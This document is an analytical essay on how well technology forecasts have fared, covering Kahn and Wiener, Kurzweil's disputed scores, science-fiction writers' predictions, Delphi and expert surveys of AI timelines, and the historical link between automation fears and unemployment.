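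The score depends heavily on how much credit a forecast gets for coming close. If Hines had counted his near misses as hits, his figure would have been 74 percent. Vague wording also makes forecasts harder to score. Albright's judges agreed closely about satellite broadcasts to homes, which either exist or don't. They disagreed most about items like "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", which would be true in almost any year.

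### Whether Kahn and Wiener were overconfident

Muehlhauser concluded that the forecasters were hugely overconfident. From their remark about even-money bets, he inferred that they had given each of the hundred forecasts a chance above 83 percent and expected 90 to 95 of them to come true. About 45 did. Ordinary people without training were better calibrated in studies up to 1980. When they said they were 90 percent sure of an answer to a general-knowledge question, they were right 70 to 80 percent of the time.

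Muehlhauser also considered a milder reading, in which Kahn and Wiener meant only that 90 to 95 of the items had a "great likelihood" of happening, perhaps 65 to 90 percent. They should then have expected about 59 to 86 hits, which is still more than they got. So they expected too many hits even if their remark about betting isn't taken literally, though the excess is smaller.

Some of the errors shared a cause, however. A single cut in space budgets could make a dozen space forecasts wrong at once, so 45 or 50 misses may come from far fewer wrong assumptions. Nobody in 1967 polled other experts on the same hundred items, so there is no way to tell whether Kahn and Wiener did better or worse than their contemporaries would have.

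### Kurzweil's grades for himself

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described what life would be like in 2009, 2019 and later years. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), by the science journalist John Rennie in IEEE Spectrum, reports that in January 2010 Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 and judged 89 entirely correct, 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, and one simply wrong. By October he counted 147 predictions in the same book. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) marked 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, and claimed a score of 86 percent.

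Outsiders scored Kurzweil's predictions much lower than he did. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) split them into 172 statements and asked volunteers from two websites to rate them, giving each volunteer a different random order to prevent them from picking favourites. In the first group, eighteen people signed up and nine did the work. Of the statements they assessed, they rated 42 percent true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. For a second group, recruited through a volunteering site, the figures were 30 and 57 percent. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. The New Atlantis reported that Alex Knapp of *Forbes* had also found most of the 2009 predictions wrong, including one that the economy would keep expanding in what turned out to be a recession year.

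The programmer Dan Luu gave the lowest score. In *Futurist predictions* (2022), he graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited to support the 86 percent figure. Luu accepted 4 of the 59 predictions as correct, or 7 percent.

Kurzweil's score is 86, 42, 30 or 7 percent, depending on who is grading. The samples differ somewhat, but most of the spread comes from how graders interpret ordinary words. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" in 2009. He marked this correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore music players on their sleeves. He also marked correct his prediction of displays that project images onto the eye, because some military units had them and he had never said they would be common.

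Rennie had a good test for readings like these, which was to ask whether the forecast was already true when Kurzweil made it. In 2005 Kurzweil told a conference that computers would disappear by 2010, absorbed into clothing and the surroundings. If that only meant that small devices would be popular, it had already happened, and many people in the audience probably had one in their pocket. His much-praised 1990 forecast that people would shop and look things up online had also already happened, since the French were doing both in 1987 on the Minitel network, which had almost three million terminals.

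Scores also depend on how a forecast is divided into separate predictions. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second true, which counts as one correct prediction out of two even though the only interesting claim failed. Luu similarly noticed that the predictions that passed tended to be boring. One was that cochlear implants, whose use had been growing slowly for years, would be widely used in 2019.

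Kurzweil got some difficult things right. He predicted in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did it in 1997. A commenter who revisited Armstrong's results in 2020 thought Kurzweil had erred mostly by expecting too much change in hardware and biology, and that his software forecasts had done much better. Several of the software forecasts for 2019, such as live translation, had come true only in the few years before the deadline.

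### Larger samples

Kahn and Kurzweil are famous for their forecasts, so they may not be typical. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to grade people who had thought about the future but were famous for something else. He chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. For his article *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), the firm Arb Research collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and ignored their fiction. Its staff extracted the predictions and worked with contractors to score them. The table covers predictions about events at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky left out the ambiguous cases and near misses, and the last column gives the results if they count as failures.

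| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Score without these | Score with these as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their telephone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Arb's scorers rated the difficulty of each prediction by how far it departed from what people thought at the time. Asimov got 10 of the difficult ones right and 11 wrong, slightly better than he did on the rest. Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong.

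These scores are weak evidence of how well the writers predicted dates. Most of the predictions had no clear deadline, so Arb assigned them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Of the predictions that were clearly right or wrong, only 18 were difficult, purely technical and firmly dated, and 11 of those were right.

Karnofsky concluded that people often get 40 to 50 percent of interesting predictions right, and that their main fault is overconfidence. This seems a fair summary of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts as well. Karnofsky was defending his own argument that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and he wrote that even Asimov's hit rate would be enough to take the idea seriously.

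Luu accused him of overstating the predictions' accuracy. The predictions that Arb had marked "unambiguously right" included two items that could not have turned out false: a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport, and a remark that people "may well" use computers to the full to foster creativity.

Karnofsky and Luu also disagreed about a later grading of Kurzweil's 105 predictions for 2019. Karnofsky concluded that 52 percent were flatly false, and that false or weakly false predictions outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. Luu objected that these figures add up all the graders' votes, although some graders had skipped many items. That count also makes 12 percent of the predictions true, but only 3 of the 105 round to "true" when the votes for each prediction are averaged first. Luu was right about the votes, but the drop from 12 percent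 to 3 percent is partly due to averaging, which pulls scores towards the middle. The same method also reduces the share of "false" predictions from 52 percent to about 30 percent, or 32 predictions.

Luu's own study started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, which avoids choosing people for their successes or failures. Besides rating Kurzweil's predictions 7 percent accurate, Luu rated the physicist Michio Kaku's 3 percent and the business writer Patrick Dixon's 10 percent. The predictions of Alvin Toffler and several others were too vague to score. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right, and the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his bets. Luu's explanation is that good forecasters know their subject in detail, while futurists apply one or two big ideas to everything.

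That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Luu admits to picking the successful forecasters from memory. Yegge mostly looked five to ten years ahead, and Caplan wins by betting against people who have said something rash. Dixon's example supports Luu's view better. In 1998 Dixon saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and inferred that homes would have large numbers of them by 2005. The trend was real, but people bought mobile phones instead, and a forecaster can't infer what customers will want from a price curve.

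Even counting the predictions is difficult. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer asked a language model to extract the predictions from one of Asimov's newspaper articles. It found between 6 and 17, depending on the run. A newer model was more consistent, and 7 of the 10 predictions that matched Arb's got the same score as Arb had given them, though Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the scores closer together.

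### Recent forecasts of AI

AI forecasters now more often make predictions that others can check. Each year's State of AI Report ends with about ten such predictions for the next twelve months. The report has graded 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for partial hits. Kahn and Wiener did about as well looking thirty-three years ahead, which mainly shows that forecasters choose how hard to make their predictions and that hit rates mean little without some measure of difficulty.

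*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research and becoming superhuman within about three years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, an event predicted to be two years away would take about three. But the grading covers only 2025, and METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up after October of that year.

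Another forecast of human-level AI by 2027, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, is harder to grade because its main date has not arrived. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of the essay's major predictions on track, one clearly wrong (that openly available models would fade), two open and two too early to judge. An "on track" rating is still a forecast, and the score could change a great deal.

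The blog post *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) attaches probabilities to its forecasts so that its confidence can be graded. In each of five areas, such as video games and mathematics, it gives AI about an 80 percent chance of managing one task by the end of the year and about a 20 percent chance of managing a harder one. If these probabilities are well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. With only five easier tasks, though, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see three or fewer of them achieved about a quarter of the time, assuming the results are independent.

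### What a missed date proves

Decades of failed dates make it only somewhat more likely that human-level AI will never come, though critics often conclude from them that it won't. Suppose that in 1960 someone gave "never" a 50 percent chance and spread the other 50 percent evenly over the next 200 years, or a quarter of a percentage point per year. By 2026, 66 years had passed without the event, which rules out 16.5 of those points. That leaves 50 points for "never" and 33.5 for the years still to come, so the chance of "never" rises from 50 percent to 50/83.5, or about 60 percent.

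So 66 years of nothing should move this person only from 50 percent to 60. The result depends on how soon they had expected the machine:

| If it comes at all, it comes within | Chance of "never" after 66 years |
|---|---|
| 200 years | 60% |
| 100 years | 75% |
| 70 years | 95% |

Missed dates therefore count heavily against someone who was sure the machine would come soon or not at all, but hardly anyone believed that. Simon's reasons for thinking twenty years would be enough did not imply that the machine would be impossible if it took longer, so when 1980 passed, the sensible conclusion was that his timetable was wrong.

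The number of failed forecasts doesn't enter the calculation either. If twenty people name 1980, and no machine has arrived by then, that is still only one observation about machines. The twenty failures do say something about forecasters, namely that those who publish dates tend to publish early ones, and this is a good reason to distrust the next date. In the example with 200 years, the chance for any single coming year has even gone up slightly, from 0.25 to 0.30 percent, because the same 200 years now have fewer left in them. (All this ignores what machines have learned to do since 1960, which ought to count for much more than the calendar.)

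Lists of famous failures are also a biased sample. A critic in The New York Review of Books who discussed Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations chose human hibernation and programmed dreams as examples. Hibernation was one of their worst forecasts, but the list also included home computers and pocket phones. Futurists, on the other hand, pick out their successes. Luu pointed out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4 percent right has 20 successes to advertise.

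Kurzweil complained that one of his critics had listed only eight of his 147 predictions, three accurate and five false. The complaint was reasonable, but Armstrong's volunteers worked through randomly ordered lists and still rated fewer than half of his predictions accurate.

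## What surveys of experts have shown since 1964

The famous forecasts come from people who wanted to publish a date. Surveys also include experts who would never have volunteered one, so they should represent more fairly what a field expects.

### The 1964 Delphi study

RAND's analysts developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The experts never meet, which is meant to stop them from following the most persuasive speaker or defending an opinion only because they have stated it in public. Theodore Gordon, a consultant to RAND, and Olaf Helmer, a mathematician there, used the method to forecast up to fifty years ahead in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964).

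Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. More than half of the 82 worked for RAND or advised it. The others included Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Gordon and Helmer set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They sent each panel four questionnaires about two months apart.

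In the first round, the science panel proposed 49 breakthroughs that might come within fifty years. In the second, each member estimated how likely each breakthrough was to come in each of several periods. Gordon and Helmer used these estimates to find the year by which each member gave a breakthrough an even chance, then took the group's median. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975, and half of the answers fell between 1972 and 1988. In the third round, members who disagreed with the majority gave their reasons, and in the fourth, everyone could read those reasons and choose a new date.

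The automation panel ended up with these dates, among others:

| Event | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control tracks all aircraft | 1974 | 1970–1977 |
| Managers and planners widely use automatic decision-making | 1979 | 1977–1997 |
| A machine scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 |
| People extend their intelligence by connecting brains to computers | 2010 | 1985–2600 |
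| International agreements guarantee everyone an economic minimum, paid for by automation | 2024 | 2018–2100 |

Gordon and Helmer listed the events in order of their median dates. They placed grammatically correct machine translation, and office automation that would displace a quarter of the work force, between the events in the first and second rows, so the panel expected both in the mid to late 1970s.

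Nearly all the panelists considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem. A third expected social upheaval, but most thought countermeasures would prevent the worst of it. They rated ten countermeasures and ranked new kinds of jobs and retraining highest. They ranked laws to protect household and service jobs from automation last, judging them ineffective, undesirable and unlikely. The panel largely took the autonomy thesis for granted, since its members discussed how society should adapt to automation and hardly considered restricting it.

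### How the question about machine intelligence changed

Gordon and Helmer first asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth. At least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then asked instead when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150, and the median answer was 1995. In the last round they explained that "comprehend" only meant being able to respond to questions printed in English. The median moved to 1990, and the range covering the middle half of the answers narrowed from forty years to sixteen.

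The experts came closer to agreement, but on a much narrower question than the one they started with. Some of the agreement may also have come from changes in who answered. In the automation panel, 42 percent of participants filled in only one of the four questionnaires, and 15 percent filled in all four. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged both problems, and said that showing people the group's answers puts mild social pressure on them.

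One panelist objected that a published forecast can change the thing it predicts. Gordon and Helmer answered that if announcing a probability *x* changes the real probability to *f*(*x*), the forecaster has to find a value for which *f*(*x*) = *x*. For example, if the chance of a war is 20 percent without any announcement, and governments are frightened into reducing that chance by 5 points for every 10 points in the announced figure, the consistent forecast is about 13 percent. A self-defeating forecast like this one has exactly one consistent value. A self-fulfilling forecast can have several, so an optimistic forecast and a pessimistic one could each come true if people believed it.

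### How the 1964 dates turned out

No machine in 1990 or 2000 could read a range of IQ questions in English and score above 150. Language models first came anywhere near that level in the 2020s, more than thirty years after the panel's median. Gordon and Helmer also asked respondents for the year by which they were 90 percent confident an event would happen. It was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year for an even chance. If the IQ question followed this pattern, the panel was 90 percent confident of having the machine by about 2011.

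The space panel expected a permanent base on the moon by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000, neither of which happened. The population panel's median forecast for 2000 was 5.1 billion people, a billion too low. Von Foerster's doomsday formula was closer, at 0.8 billion too high, but being closer in one year did not make it the better theory, because unlike the panel it did not allow for birth control.

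In RAND's own, more favorable review, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) wrote that many of the predictions had come true, including artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automatic translators. Bauman credits the panels for these events without checking the dates. Americans could already buy the contraceptive pill in 1960. Automatic translation came decades late. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect.

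Other Delphi studies had similar trouble. For *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977), researchers asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions. The predictions had been too optimistic, and many contributors were thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

It is also unclear how much expertise contributed to the forecasts. A 1972 Bell Canada study asked 25 housewives and 26 experts about future communications in the home, and the two groups' answers hardly differed. Some six years or more after Gordon and Helmer's study, graduate students ranked its automation events by expected date, and their rankings typically had a correlation of about 0.7 with the panel's. This was only a classroom exercise, and the students had the benefit of the extra years, but the panel's dates may have reflected general educated opinion more than special knowledge of computers.

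### What computer scientists expected in 1972

In 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. He asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of those who answered, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said later than that. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) Muehlhauser knew of no earlier survey on human-level AI, though the 1964 question about IQ tests comes close. The next one he knew of was in 2005.

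These answers are much more cautious than the well-known quotations. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation, and in 1970 I. J. Good's best guess was 1994. Only about a quarter of Michie's respondents expected human-level AI by 1992. If the middle group's answers were spread evenly over their thirty years, the median was about 2014. Timing probably explains some of the difference, since by 1972 many researchers had seen early successes lead nowhere. But Good's guess was only two years old, so the people whose forecasts became famous were also more optimistic than most of their colleagues.

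Michie's respondents were still too optimistic as a group. About 59 percent chose a period that ended by 2022, and no machine had reached the adult human level in all areas by then. Michie apparently did not ask how confident they were, so nobody can tell whether they were overconfident or had picked the most likely of three answers. Some researchers would have found any single date absurd. In 1977 John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI project, said the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that this would take five to 500 years.

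### Twenty years away

*How We're Predicting AI*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, used a database of 257 predictions about AI. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had compiled it by searching in print and online. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. More than a third of the dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

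Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular suspicion, sometimes called the Maes–Garreau law, that people predict wonderful technologies for just before their own deaths. If this were true, a forecaster aged 30 would typically choose a date about fifty years away, and one aged 70 a date about ten years away. They compared the predicted dates with the forecasters' life expectancies and found no such pattern. Young and old alike tended to say about twenty years. A date that far away is close enough to interest readers and funders, and too distant for anyone to check soon, which may be why it is popular. (The paper also reported that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, but Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, later traced that result to a spreadsheet error.)

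The cluster is weaker evidence about the field than it looks. Muehlhauser examined a related collection of forecasts and found that about 70 percent came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Futurists who talk to one another tend to arrive at similar dates, so their forecasts count for less than the same number of independent opinions. Kruel's interviews are more like a survey, because he approached people and asked them.

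### The surveys of the 2020s

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers that Grace and her colleagues ran in 2023 and published in 2025, the most recent large one available at the time. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, compared with 2060 a year earlier.

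The same researchers gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour, 69 years later. This is puzzling because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues explained the gap by saying that full automation also requires companies to use the machines. But the instructions in Grace's questionnaire were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so most of the gap probably comes from the wording. People may find it easier to imagine a machine doing a task than replacing a surgeon or a teacher. Even with a fixed definition, the framing of the question can move the date by ten to fifteen years. For example, asking for the year in which the chance reaches 50 percent gives a different result from asking for the chance by a given year.

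The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and skilled forecasters. Its survey of April and May 2026 defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile by 2025 standards on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system also has to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

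*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Both dates assume that the milestone is reached before 2100, to which the median member of each group gave an 80 percent chance. Together, the experts' medians imply about a 40 percent chance (half of 80) of reaching the milestone by 2050 and a 50 percent chance by about 2057. Newspapers that report "experts say 2050" leave out that assumption and make the experts seem more optimistic than they were.

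Strictly speaking, the panelists predicted the year in which more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. This lets the institute score the forecasts, but it also makes the results easy to misread. If every panelist thinks an outcome is 60 percent likely, 100 percent of them may name it as the most likely one. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* discussed an error involving this kind of question in the panel's first report, and the institute then revised the report.

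The next table compares how far ahead each survey's median date was. The comparison is rough because the milestones differ and the last date is conditional.

| Survey | Milestone | Median | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and Helmer, 1964 | IQ score above 150 | 1990 | 26 |
| Michie, 1972 | Adult human level | about 2014 | 42 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Better at every task | 2060 | 38 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Better at every task | 2047 | 24 |
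| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Better than top professionals at non-physical work | 2050 | 24 |

Surveyed experts have changed their forecasts for human-level AI considerably. They became more cautious after the 1960s, then shortened their forecasts by 13 years in a single year. Such a large shift among thousands of researchers suggests that they were reacting to what new models could do, and that they had never had firm grounds for their previous forecast. Critics' claim that experts always put human-level AI twenty years away roughly describes the published predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied, but not these survey results.

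The 2026 panel may have been too cautious about the near future. The institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. AI could complete tasks of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase the experts expected by the end of the year had therefore appeared in less than three weeks. One result on software tasks is weak evidence about every non-physical occupation, but AI progressed faster here than the panel expected, the reverse of what happened to the panels of 1964.

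### Who answers

The superforecasters earned their title by forecasting other subjects. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of them were among the most accurate 2 percent in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and they continued to do well on geopolitical questions for several years. This is good evidence that they can weigh information and avoid overconfidence, but not that they can predict when something will be invented twenty years ahead, which nobody has had time to test.

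Some people who run AI companies expect a much earlier date than the panel does. Sarma and colleagues noted that the forecasters who put artificial general intelligence one to four years away included leaders of the most advanced laboratories. Their forecasts deserve attention because they can see models that the public can't. But people who expect AI to change the world soon are also more likely to start or join an AI company, and they gain if customers and investors share that expectation. Their forecasts alone don't show how much they rely on inside knowledge and how much on the beliefs that led them to the company.

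## Fear of automation and the unemployment rate

Nearly all the automation experts whom Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer surveyed in 1964 considered unemployment caused by machines a very serious problem. By 1966 the alarm in the United States had mostly died down. Computers had kept improving, but unemployment had fallen. This suggests that predictions that machines will end work become more common when jobs are scarce, and if that is generally true, they are better evidence about the job market than about the machines.

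### Economists in good and bad times

Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth observed in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015) that worries about technology have often appeared when growth was weak. John Maynard Keynes wrote his lectures on the future of work in 1928, after a dismal decade for the British economy, and revised them in 1930 to account for the Depression. Langdon Winner published a book on technology out of control in the stagnant economy of the late 1970s. The economist Lawrence Summers took up the subject in the weak years after the 2007–9 recession.

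During the Depression, economists disagreed about whether machines were causing unemployment. Ewan Clague, later the US commissioner of labor statistics, wrote in 1935 that machines were displacing workers faster than industry could reabsorb them, and that age and death would in time eliminate the surplus of older workers. Edna Lonigan, an economist at the Department of Labor, answered in 1939 that unemployment had "little to do with machines" and blamed the price system for failing to create new jobs.

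The same slumps produced the opposite worry. In 1938 Alvin Hansen feared that innovation was exhausted and growth was over. After the 2007–9 recession, Robert Gordon argued that technical progress had become too slow, while others feared that robots were advancing too fast. The two groups can hardly both have been right about the pace of technology, so at least one was probably inferring it from the state of the economy.

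This is good evidence that slumps make people look for deep causes. It is weaker evidence for the claim about jobs, because Mokyr and his co-authors gave examples but did not count how often economists worried in good years.

### Counting phrases in the press

In *Narrative Economics*, the Yale economist Robert Shiller (2019) used a medical model of epidemics to describe how popular stories about the economy spread. People who tell a story pass it on at a contagion rate *c* and lose interest at a rate *r*. Before anyone else has heard the story, each teller passes it to *c*/*r* others on average, and it spreads if that number is above one. In Shiller's illustration, *c* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.05, so each teller passes the story to ten people. Hard times could raise *c*, since people who have lost a job have a reason to talk about the cause. In an excerpt from the book, Shiller (2019) wrote that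 nineteenth-century fears of machinery were most contagious in depressions, when many people were unemployed.

Use of the phrase "technological unemployment" matches the unemployment rate fairly well. The phrase first appeared in 1917, spread quickly from 1928 and peaked in books in 1933, when about a quarter of American workers were unemployed. For the period after the Second World War, Shiller tracked the words "automation" and "artificial intelligence" in newspapers instead. According to Prospect, he found peaks in the 1960s, 1980s, 1990s and 2010s.

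The later peaks in fear of automation match the unemployment rate less closely. Unemployment was high in the early 1960s and early 1980s, but below 6 percent in 1995, when Jeremy Rifkin published *The End of Work*. It was near a fifty-year low when Shiller gave Business Insider a chart in which "artificial intelligence" appeared about ten times as often as "technological unemployment" ever had. Some slumps also passed without a peak in fear. Unemployment reached 9 percent in 1975 and 10 percent in late 2009, but internet searches about automation rose sharply only around 2016, when the rate was back below 5 percent.

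Some of this mismatch comes from the words being counted. Unlike "technological unemployment", which describes a fear, "automation" and "artificial intelligence" are names of technologies, so an advertisement for office equipment or a story about a chess program adds to the count. The journalist Daniel Akst, in *Automation Anxiety*, recalled that Americans mostly blamed the economic troubles of the 1970s and 1980s on Japanese imports. If he is right, the early 1980s peak may partly reflect companies buying computers.

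### The alarm of the 1960s

The alarm of the 1960s is the best evidence that fear of automation rises with unemployment, though even then the two did not move together exactly. Newspapers began writing a great deal about automation around 1955, when unemployment was low. Journalists called the recession of 1957–58 the "Automation Recession", although later accounts described it as an ordinary cyclical dip, according to Fortune (2026). The pollster Samuel Lubell heard few people mention automation in the spring of 1958, when unemployment was above 7 percent. In 1959, when the rate was lower, every third or fourth worker he interviewed could describe someone who had lost a job to a machine.

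Unemployment rose to about 7 percent again in 1961, in the first months of the Kennedy administration. *Time* wrote about "the automation jobless", and the secretary of labor warned of workers left on a "slag heap", according to Pessimists Archive, a newsletter on the history of such fears. Two years later *Life* photographed a machine tool called the Milwaukee-Matic surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace. A union official at a plant with one of the machines said 60 percent of the members would be out of a job without a shorter working week.

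*Life* also reported that American factories were using 180 of these machines. If each had replaced 18 people, together they had eliminated 3,240 jobs, equal to less than a tenth of one percent of the about four million Americans out of work that year. The photograph accurately showed what one machine could do in one factory, but job losses on this scale could not explain national unemployment.

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Johnson a memorandum. Its members included the economists Robert Heilbroner and Gunnar Myrdal and the chemist Linus Pauling. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with automatic machinery. The committee argued that cybernated industry could produce almost without limit with fewer and fewer workers, so "the traditional link between jobs and incomes is being broken".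 It concluded that the government should guarantee every family an adequate income as a matter of right, whether or not anyone in it worked.

Later that year Johnson signed a law creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which Kennedy had advocated. Its members included the sociologist Daniel Bell, who would soon chair the Commission on the Year 2000. In 1956 Bell had called predictions of unattended factories and a jobless population "silly".

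The commission's report, published in February 1966, rejected the idea that technology had caused much of the unemployment, though it called technical change "a major factor in the displacement and temporary unemployment of particular workers". It argued that demand had grown too slowly to employ everyone. If output per worker rises by 3 percent a year and the number of people who want to work rises by 1.5 percent, firms have to sell about 4.5 percent more each year to keep the unemployment rate steady. If sales grow by 6 percent, employers hire faster than new workers arrive, and automation draws little attention. If sales grow by only 2 percent, employment falls by about 1 percent with the same rise in output per worker.

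By the time the report came out, unemployment was 3.8 percent. The *Wall Street Journal* had already declared the alarm false in 1965, noting that a big convention of car workers had not mentioned automation. The timing fits the commission's explanation well, but the recovery was not a clean test of it, because Congress had cut taxes in 1964 and the war in Vietnam soon added military spending and drafted young men who would otherwise have needed work.

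Heilbroner still thought that even if machines created other work, people would eventually run out of things to buy. In a review of Herbert Simon's *The Shape of Automation*, he scoffed at Simon's forecast that the average family would earn $28,000 in 1966 dollars soon after 2000. If that growth continued for a century, the average family would earn $224,000, and Heilbroner could not imagine anyone spending that much unless the economy became "a collective vomitorium". Simon replied that people, given a little warning, would think of reasonable ways to spend the money "without vomiting". Simon was right that wants would keep growing but much too optimistic about incomes, which later stagnated for the middle class.

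Many people at the time expected to work less and looked forward to it. In 1967 Herman Kahn predicted a four-day week and thirteen weeks of vacation. Like much else in his forecasts, this extended a real trend. Mokyr and his co-authors cite figures showing that the working week in American manufacturing fell from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930. At that rate, it would have fallen to about 25 hours by 2015.

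### Six periods compared

For the 2010s, the table uses the decade's best-known estimate, made in 2013 by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. For 2026, it uses a May 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years.

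| Period | US unemployment | Leading prediction | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920s | 3.9% in 1927 | Machines will displace workers faster than new industries can hire them | About 25% in 1933, after a stock market crash and bank failures |
| 1930s | About 25% in 1933 | Unemployment caused by machines will stay high | Below 2% in 1944, during the war |
| 1960s | About 7% in 1961 | Machines will break the link between jobs and incomes | 3.8% in early 1966 |
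| Around 1980 | 10.8% in late 1982 | Robots and office computers may rule out full employment for good | 5.3% in 1989 |
| 2010s | About 7.5% in 2013 | Computers could take over 47% of jobs in a decade or two | Below 4% in 2019 |
| 2026 | 4.0% in November | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs by about 2030 | Not yet known |

Unemployment was high in four of the six periods, which supports the proposition. But the table includes only periods that historians remember for alarm about automation, so it leaves out slumps that people blamed on something else, such as the one in 1975.

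The last column is also weaker evidence against these predictions than it seems. When unemployment is near its peak, it will almost certainly be lower a few years later, regardless of automation's effects. Anyone who predicts during a slump that joblessness will be permanent will therefore soon look foolish, even if they had good reasons.

The evidence against the fears of the 2010s is better. ITIF (2017), a Washington think tank that generally favors new technology, measured how quickly some occupations grew and others shrank. If computers had been transforming work faster than earlier machines did, this turnover should have risen. Over the previous twenty years, it had run at only 38 percent of its level between 1950 and 2000. That refutes the claim that an unprecedented upheaval was already under way, but it does not refute predictions about the 2020s or 2030s.

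### The labor secretary's warning of 1927

James Davis, the US secretary of labor, gave his warning when unemployment was 3.9 percent. In a speech that Conversable Economist quotes, Davis, a former iron puddler, described what machines were doing to trades like his. He said one worker with a machine now made as many bottles of one type as 41 glassblowers once had. The week before, he had watched a new process for rolling sheet steel with six times the capacity of the old one.

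Davis expected new industries to absorb the displaced workers in the long run, as they always had, and he opposed any limit on machinery. But he thought inventors had recently been developing machines faster than new industries, and asked whether the country faced "a state of chronic and increasing unemployment". He wanted a way to support people until they found other work. He also thought restricting immigration had saved the country from something much worse.

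The case counts against the proposition because jobs were not scarce, though a little less than the 3.9 percent figure suggests. That figure is a later estimate by historians, and the government had no official unemployment rate in 1927. The Department of Labor produced its first one in 1928, at a senator's request, and arrived at 7.4 percent. It had compared the unemployed only with wage earners, leaving out farmers and other self-employed people. Americans who read that figure during a boom wondered what was wrong, and the economist Sumner Slichter told them that the most serious cause was technological unemployment. Stuart Chase's book *Men and Machines*, which warned of accelerating unemployment, came out in May 1929, five months before the crash.

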